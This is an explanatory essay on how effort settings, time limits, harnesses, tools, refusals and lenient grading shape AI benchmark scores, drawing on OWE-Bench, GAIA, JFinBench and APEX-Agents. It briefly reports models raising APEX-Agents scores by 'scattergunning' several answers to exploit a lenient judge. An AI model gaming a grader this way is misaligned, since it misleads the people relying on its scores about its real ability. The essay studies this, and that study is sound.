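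These estimates compare models at large budgets, so they don't show that a test with a small budget would have missed the progress. Such a test could have detected some of it, because newer models tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens on every benchmark. Once they began to succeed, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, release date made little difference to this gain. A small fixed budget would therefore understate recent progress in mathematics, hacking and command-line work more than in software repair or medical advice.

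### A deadline that no run reached

Test conditions can lower a score even when they don't restrict the model. In OWE-Bench, the harness tells the agent how long it has, and Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 plans its work around that number. They gave it the aircraft design task with the same tools and instructions, and told it that it had either four or eight hours. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight (95% interval, 8.2 to 20.7).

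With a four-hour limit, Opus typically stopped after about 1.1 hours, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs also finished within four hours. The longer limit led Opus to work for longer and space out its test flights. No run reached its limit in either group, so the extra time didn't help by preventing the harness from cutting runs off.

Cole and colleagues repeated the experiment with other limits, another task and another model:

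| Task and model | Stated limit, hours | Average hours worked | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Opus 5.5 | 4 → 8 | 1.2 → 2.5 | +14.3 |
| Aircraft, Opus 5.5 | 8 → 16 | 2.5 → 8.9 | +10.8 |
| Storm surge forecast, Opus 5.5 | 4 → 8 | 2.3 → 3.4 | +7.1 |
| Aircraft, GLM-5.3 | 8 → 16 | 1.6 → 1.6 | none detected |

The sixteen-hour aircraft runs took place three days after the eight-hour ones, so a change in the service could have affected that comparison. The storm surge runs all took place at the same time. The effect of changing the time limit depends on the model, since GLM-5.3 ignored the stated limit and GPT-6.1 Sol usually works until its time runs out.

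The lower aircraft score is a fair measure of how Opus behaves with a four-hour deadline, but it understates the best design Opus can produce in that time. Opus left most of the four hours unused and could clearly have done better by continuing. The test allowed it to continue, though, and deciding when a design is good enough is part of an engineer's job. A customer who gives Opus the same deadline should expect it to finish early too.

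### The same model in different harnesses

Starace tested how the harness affects performance on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from the two easier levels, with three attempts per question. The first harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second is more elaborate and has the model plan, act and rate its own progress in separate roles. The third has the model write a complete plan without using tools and then carry it out.

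On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in ReAct. That figure excludes runs broken by a software defect, which mainly affected Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Counting the broken runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The true gap probably lies in between, because counting those runs lowers the harness's score for an unrelated fault, while excluding them could inflate it if the defect occurred more often on difficult questions. On the easier questions, excluding the broken runs shrank the gap for Opus instead, from 13 points to 3.

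The harness mattered less for some models. The gap on the harder questions was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5, and the defect affected neither model. The most capable Claude model gained the most from a planning harness on the harder questions, which doesn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the gaps between harnesses. ReAct had a different web tool from the other harnesses, so some of the difference may come from the tools rather than how the harness organised the work. All five models also ran with reasoning off, so a harness that makes a model write a plan may have replaced some of the planning that reasoning normally provides. Such a harness might add less at higher reasoning effort.

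Spreadsheet tasks show more clearly what a harness changes. Poeltl and colleagues ran their financial modelling tasks through up to four kinds of product per model: the developer's chat app, a coding agent, an Excel add-in and a harness they built themselves. The same model's pass rate could differ sharply between products, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and in Claude for Excel, but numerical accuracy was largely stable across the commercial products. Workbooks from the Excel add-ins were harder to audit than those from the chat apps, and often lacked named inputs, sources for assumptions or notes on the formulas.

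This suggests that the accuracy of the calculations depended mostly on the model, while the workbook's finish depended more on the product around it. The evidence is limited because each agent made only one scored attempt per task. Poeltl and colleagues also don't credit any single component, since each product has its own tools, default settings and way of editing the file. An accountant choosing software would want to know the whole product's pass rate, but someone comparing models might learn more from numerical accuracy.

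The gap can be just as wide on tests of abstract reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted that month in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard result alone would suggest that nearly a third of the test was beyond the model. Comparing the adapted result with another company's standard one would credit Astra for its setup as well as its reasoning.

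### When the model refuses

A model can also fail because it declines the task. Refusals depress scores on the benchmark GDPx, for example. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks, scores a on the rest and gets nothing for refusals, its overall score is

$$S = (1-r)\,a$$

so a model that refuses 5% of tasks and scores 80% on the others ends up with 76%. Those four lost points show how the model or its provider's safety filter handles certain requests, not how well it would have done the work.

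Dropping the refused tasks can still skew the score, because they may be harder or easier than the rest. It also hides how often customers would get no work from the model. Some refusals may come from a content filter rather than the model. In the GAIA experiment, content filters accounted for a small share of the runs that never finished, and Starace counted those runs as wrong in the main analysis.

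### Hidden ability or generous scoring?

Some researchers argue that models score below their ability when their budgets are small. McFadyen and colleagues compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, and their FrontierMath results fit that view. When models could go beyond the usual budget, scores rose by 11.4 points without feedback on whether their answers were right and by 11.9 points with it, so the feedback made almost no difference. The deadline experiment also supports this view, because Opus could do better work than it delivered.

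Oracle feedback makes other gains harder to interpret. The table shows how much a model's score rose from its first submission to its best resubmission.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, points | Gain with oracle feedback, points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

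(These gains start from the first answer, not from the usual budget. This is why SWE-Bench Pro can gain so much here and so little from extra tokens: models made most of their useful resubmissions early.)

Feedback clearly improved the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the total gain. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so the models couldn't work through the options, but the models could keep submitting answers until the harness stopped them.

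Even without feedback, the scoring is lenient, because one correct submission earns full credit no matter what the model submits afterwards. The researchers therefore rescored those attempts using only the first or the last submission, which is closer to what a user would receive. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest fall on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers once they found them. That can only be true when scoring the last submission, since SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 12.7 points after the first.

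The results on serial and parallel scaling held under all three scoring rules, so the benefit of larger budgets doesn't come only from picking the best submission. But the scores overstate what users get. McFadyen and colleagues report this check without figures, so we can't tell how much of the 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam would remain if only the last answer counted.

Picking the best result can also make grading errors look like ability. On HealthBench, splitting the same total budget across ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 50% to 78%. Success meant a score above 0.38, and the automated judge's scores differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors were as often too low as too high and so cancel out. That works for an average, but picking the best of ten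 favors answers that were scored too high. If ten answers each deserved 0.20 and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, each answer would pass 23% of the time, and at least one would pass 92% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the judge's errors tended to cluster on the same questions, but some of the HealthBench gain is probably false. This problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

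In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues found that the best of eight attempts, chosen in hindsight, scored 12.2 points more than a random one. Picking the attempt that did best on the visible cases gained 6.4 points, about half of that. That share was 71% in physical engineering and machine learning but only 34% in software. Letting the agents' own forecasts decide which attempt to submit captured 41% of the possible gain. A customer who can check the work in some way might therefore get about half of the benefit that a best-of-N score suggests.

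There is a further objection to treating budget gains as ability that was there all along. If a larger budget simply removed an obstacle, it should help every model with similar room to improve. In practice, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than the newer models did, despite having the same tokens and tools. Likewise, the full range of time limits in OWE-Bench added about 52 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 11 for GLM-5.3. To make good use of a long attempt, a model has to notice its mistakes, drop a failing approach and remember what it has already tried. These are abilities in their own right, and one model can have more of them than another. The difference between two models' gains measures this:

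$$\big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{large}) - S_{\text{new}}(\text{small})\big] - \big[S_{\text{old}}(\text{large}) - S_{\text{old}}(\text{small})\big]$$

If the result is positive, the newer model gained more from the same extra budget, although a model that already scores close to 100% can't gain much.

The results from parallel attempts also fit this explanation. Newer models tended to benefit less from dividing their tokens among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though one success in ten was enough for credit. With only twelve problems, this is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that the newer models were building on earlier work, not just getting more chances to guess.

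A low score at a small budget is therefore best read as a lower bound. How much higher the relevant score is depends on whether the person doing the task can tell when an attempt has succeeded. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, so a score with oracle feedback is realistic for hacking. Work like the tax memo gives no such signal, so the score for the model's last submission is the better guide.

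## How should an evaluation control for effort, tools and harness?

When two models are tested under different conditions, the gap between their published scores reflects both the models and the conditions. Researchers can separate these effects only by running more tests, and even then, how much of the gap they attribute to each may depend on which conditions they choose as the baseline.

### Splitting the difference between two scores

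Suppose model A scored S(A, P) under protocol P, and model B scored S(B, Q) under protocol Q. One way to split the difference is to compare both models under P, then add the effect of changing B's protocol:

$$S(A,P)-S(B,Q)=\big[S(A,P)-S(B,P)\big]+\big[S(B,P)-S(B,Q)\big]$$

Another is to compare both models under Q, then add the effect of changing A's protocol:

$$S(A,P)-S(B,Q)=\big[S(A,Q)-S(B,Q)\big]+\big[S(A,P)-S(A,Q)\big]$$

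In each equation, the first bracket is the model effect and the second is the protocol effect. The two equations give the same split only if both models gain equally from the change of protocol.

Two models in JFinBench, the Japanese finance exams, gained very unequally. These are the scores that Sugiura and colleagues report:

| | Without tools | With tools (Terminus-2) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
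| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 5.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 29.9 |
| Gemini's lead | 31.1 | 6.6 | |

If Google had published only Gemini's score without tools, and GLM's developer only its score with tools, Gemini would lead by 1.2 points, which is small enough to be run-to-run variation. The first equation splits that lead into a model effect of 31.1 and a protocol effect of −29.9, while the second splits it into 6.6 and −5.4. GLM could therefore be described as a much weaker model that tools brought almost level with Gemini, or as a slightly weaker one that tools helped a little.

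Both splits are correct. The two model effects differ by 24.5 points, which is how much more GLM gained from tools than Gemini did. Averaging the two effects gives about 18.9 points, but the lead was not that size when both models had tools or when neither did. Reporting all four scores is more useful.

Gemini gained less from tools than GLM partly because it had less room to improve. But tools also recovered a smaller share of the marks it had lost, 48% compared with 71% for GLM.

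The harness also affects the result. In mini-SWE-agent, GLM scored only 77.0 and Gemini led by 17.0 points, so "with tools" covers more than one test condition.

A mismatch in effort can hide progress in the same way. Without tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the older Kimi K3 by 5.9 points when both ran at low effort and by 3.5 when both ran at max. But K3 at max scored 1.5 points more than K3.1 Pro at low, so someone who compared those two results would see no improvement.

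If two models have each been scored only once, under different protocols, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the protocols. Running either model under the other's protocol gives one of the two possible ways to divide the difference. Doing this for both models also shows whether one gains more than the other from the change in protocol.

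### Choosing conditions to suit the question

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, published *Best Practice* in 2026. It advises evaluators always to grade different models' work in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise the way models produce that work based on what they want to learn.

Evaluators need matched conditions to find out whether a new model is better than an old one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets, since a newer model's advantage may appear only at large ones. But evaluators have to decide what to equalise. On JFinBench without tools, GLM at its highest effort wrote 26,400 tokens per question, four times as many as Gemini, and cost about half as much. Limiting both models to the same number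 of tokens would restrict GLM, but it could write even more if they were matched on spending.

When an evaluation measures the upper limit of a risk, getting the best out of each model matters more than keeping conditions identical. AISI tests dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what a model can do, because an attacker won't stop at the default settings. If a model needs an unusual prompt or harness to do its best, the evaluator should use it. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets also matter for risk, because they show what people with few resources could do.

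A customer wants to know how the product will perform in ordinary use. To measure that, an evaluation should use the product's normal settings, give the model one attempt at a prompt an employee might write, and count refusals as failures. The result may understate what the model can do, but it is a fair estimate of what the customer will get.

In the JFinBench example, Gemini's leads are useful for different purposes. The 31.1-point lead is the best guide to how much each model knows about Japanese finance. A firm that would give either model a terminal and web access should look at the 6.6-point lead, provided that its harness resembles Terminus-2. The 1.2-point lead is relevant to a firm choosing between Gemini without tools and GLM with them, but it is a poor basis for judging which model is better.

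### Running the comparison

To measure how effort affects scores, an evaluator should test each model at several budgets and publish the whole curve. Two curves may cross, as they did when OWE-Bench gave agents more time, and testing at a single budget would not show that. Plotting the same runs against tokens, time and cost also lets readers choose the measure that matters to them.

To measure the effects of two tools, such as search and code execution, an evaluator needs four conditions: neither tool, each tool alone, and both together. The four scores show whether the tools help each other:

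$$\text{interaction}=S(\text{both})-S(\text{search})-S(\text{code})+S(\text{neither})$$

A positive interaction means that the tools together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. For example, an agent might download a table of tax rates and then use a program to apply them. Akyürek and colleagues ran three of these conditions on finance and legal questions, but not code execution alone, so their scores can't show an interaction.

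The condition without tools should use the same multi-turn harness as the condition with tools. Otherwise, any benefit of working in several steps will look like a benefit of the tools. The follow-up search experiment in OWE-Bench avoided this problem by removing only web access.

Small effects are easier to detect when both conditions use the same tasks and the analysis compares results task by task. If a share g of n tasks goes from fail to pass and a share l goes from pass to fail, the standard error of the gain is roughly

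$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(g+l)-(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose higher effort raises a score from 75% to 80% on 100 tasks. If 20 tasks improve and 15 get worse, the standard error is 5.9 points, about the same as if each effort level had been tested on different tasks. If seven improve and two get worse, the standard error is 3.0 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point gain, the evaluator would need about 1,090 tasks in the first case and 270 in the second.

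Few professional benchmarks have that many tasks. Repeated runs average out luck within each task, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Evaluators should also alternate between the conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other, in case the provider changes its service partway through.

It is best to report two results for each model, one in a harness that every model uses and one in the best harness found for that model. Sugiura and colleagues reported both, although they tried only two harnesses for GLM and DeepSeek and three for the other models. Choosing the best harness using the same questions as the final score inflates that score slightly. With three equally good harnesses and run-to-run variation of about one point, this would add around half a point on average.

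Tuning a prompt on the test questions can inflate a score much more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that failing to separate tuning from testing is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, then 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, that would leave roughly 44 to 66 tasks for the final score, and a result of 50% would have a margin of error of 12 to 15 points. With a benchmark this small, it may be better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

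None of these controls helps readers unless the evaluator also publishes the details. A usable report would give:

- the exact model version, the company serving it and the test dates
- the effort setting, and any limits on tokens, time or steps
- the prompt, the harness and its version
- the tools, including which parts of the web the model could reach
- the number of attempts, how the evaluator chose among them, and any feedback the model received
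- the grader and its known error rate
- the average tokens, time and cost per task
- how the evaluator counted refusals and crashes.

The list should include the company serving the model because companies can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which may change its answers.

The same benchmark name can refer to different protocols. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis each have a version of GDPval, and Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a third, which uses 213 of the tasks and a single AI judge.

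### Reading the APEX-Agents leaderboard

Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data, also runs APEX-Agents, a test of 240 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated project with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat. The five highest scores on a recent version of Mercor's leaderboard were:

| Model | Effort label | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
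| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 82.4% ± 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Max | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | High | 67.8% ± 5.1 |

The "high" reasoning setting probably didn't put the Gemini models at a disadvantage. Mercor says it runs every model at maximum reasoning effort, and "high" appears to be the top setting for some Gemini models. Sugiura and colleagues also list Gemini 3.8 Flash at "high" in an experiment that used each model's highest setting.

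However, the same effort label can mean very different amounts of computation. At max effort on JFinBench without tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 4,800 tokens per question and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 23,500. APEX-Agents therefore compares models at the highest effort their developers offer, which is reasonable but doesn't equalise computation or cost.

For an older version of the test, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists Claude Fable 5.1 twice for investment banking, at 55.7% with no effort label and at 54.8% with the label "high". If the unlabeled result used max effort, going from high to max added less than a point.

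Other conditions are better matched. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the standard agent can take up to 250 steps and work for three hours. It can run code but can't search the web, so the ranking is a better guide to how well agents work through a company's own files than to how well they research a new market. Mercor also warns that results from a different revision of its agent may not be comparable.

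If the margins of error are 95% intervals, Gemini 4 Argon's 6.9-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 is just large enough to be convincing, but Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus 5.5 isn't. Because every model did the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could rank models with close scores more reliably.

Comparing scores over time is riskier. When Vidgen, Mann and colleagues introduced the test in *APEX-Agents* (January 2026), the best score was 24.0%, from Gemini 3 Flash. The leading score is now more than three times as high, but Mercor has since changed the tasks, the judge and the instructions. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. Models have surely improved a great deal too, but Mercor would have to run an old model on the new version, or a new model on the old one, to measure how much.

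Bennett and colleagues changed the judge because some models had been raising their scores by "scattergunning", which means offering several answers to a question that has only one. The old judge rewarded this because it checked only whether a response contained the right information. The new judge gives no credit for it, and the instructions warn models not to do it. Some older models still lost more than 20% on the main score under the new judge.

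The new judge wrongly rejected correct work 8.0% of the time on a held-out set of criteria that researchers had marked by hand, up from 5.3% for the old judge. Tasks have about four criteria on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. If the errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass only about 72% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, so the errors must cluster on particular tasks or be rarer in the leaderboard runs than in the held-out set.

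Models given identical instructions differed in how often they looked for information. The researchers put some necessary details in emails and chats, and told the models that they might find useful information there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these messages in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3 did much better when it searched. A firmer instruction to read the messages first could probably raise its score, so its result partly reflects a habit that is easy to correct. But skipping the messages is still a weakness for anyone who uses Kimi without that instruction.

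### What research papers leave out

Mercor publishes more about its test conditions than most academic researchers do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a research database and found 18,574 studies published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models. Only 21.2% of full-text articles and 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of all full-text articles gave the date of the test.

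Missing details matter more when a paper draws a general conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts described their findings as about "AI" in general rather than the models tested (95% interval, 47.3% to 57.9%). A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers used a small model with no reasoning or search.

The audit also found that researchers often test models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the 10.45-point figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are too late or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models.

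Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the combined effect of weak test conditions by multiplying together the share of performance that a model might keep under each one. In their example, the result is about 12% of what a leading model could achieve. They acknowledge that the calculation treats the conditions as independent and that four of the factors also reflect a change of model. Multiplying is unsafe because no single factor for missing tools fits every model. On JFinBench, GLM without tools kept 66% of the score it had with them, while Gemini kept 94%.

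The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the studies with stronger models and better settings to find out whether they are. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to enforce it. The checklist would make studies easier to repeat, and filling it in would take little work if authors recorded their settings when they ran the tests.

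### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to only a few companies.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art methods that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception during model evaluation". The methods must match both what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding and tools.

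These requirements cover the upper limit of a risk and the conditions of ordinary use. They don't make different companies' results comparable, because two developers could meet them with different budgets and harnesses. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which should at least lead developers to record their settings.

US guidance is less settled. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its contents as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary use. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* that the draft identifies internet access as an especially consequential choice because it can let models find the answers.

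The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the NIST draft in its July 2026 guidance. It says evaluators "should report reasoning effort settings alongside results" and should tune on data "distinct from the set used to report final results". It also recommends keeping full logs and recording which settings they tried and rejected.

This advice has a large gap for professional work because the network's document doesn't cover agent evaluations or tests that need specialist judgment, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. Evaluators who test whether an agent can build a financial model, for example, have to look elsewhere for guidance on harnesses.

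### Giving people a fair test

Comparisons with people raise the same problem, because human experts' results also depend on how much time they have, which sources they can use and how they understand the task. If a model and an expert work under different conditions, the gap between their scores reflects those conditions as well as their abilities.

The experts in GDPval evidently had as much time as the work required. They averaged 404 minutes per public task, while GPT-5 averaged 4.5. They must have had office software, since they produced slide decks and workbooks, but the comparison didn't match their tools to the model's web search and code execution.

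Giving the model and the professional equal time in GDPval would make little sense, since an accountant can't do a day's work in five minutes. GDPval measures whether graders prefer a model's quick draft to a professional's finished work, which is useful for an employer to know, but it doesn't show which would do better with the same number of hours.

The experts may also have known things about the client or company that weren't in the request, because the tasks came from professionals' own past work. On the other hand, when OpenAI gave GPT-5 four attempts and submitted the best, the human side still had only one piece of work. A fairer comparison would also have chosen the best work from several experts.

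*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated diagnosis cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. The physicians also had reference materials, which addressed the common complaint that doctors in such studies have to rely on memory.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
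| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

These gaps are large, and access to reference materials makes them harder to explain as differences in memory. But the result applies to generalists working without specialist help. In practice, they would probably refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist, so the comparison on emergency cases is more relevant to everyday care. Even in emergency cases, a simulation can't fully reproduce what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

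MAI-DxO is also a complete system, so its score reflects the harness as well as the underlying model. Microsoft could separate the two by running the model alone on the same cases. It could also measure how much the reference materials helped by testing some physicians without them. A hospital deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO would learn most if the study added a group of physicians who use it, with the same cases and the same limits on time and tests as those working without it.
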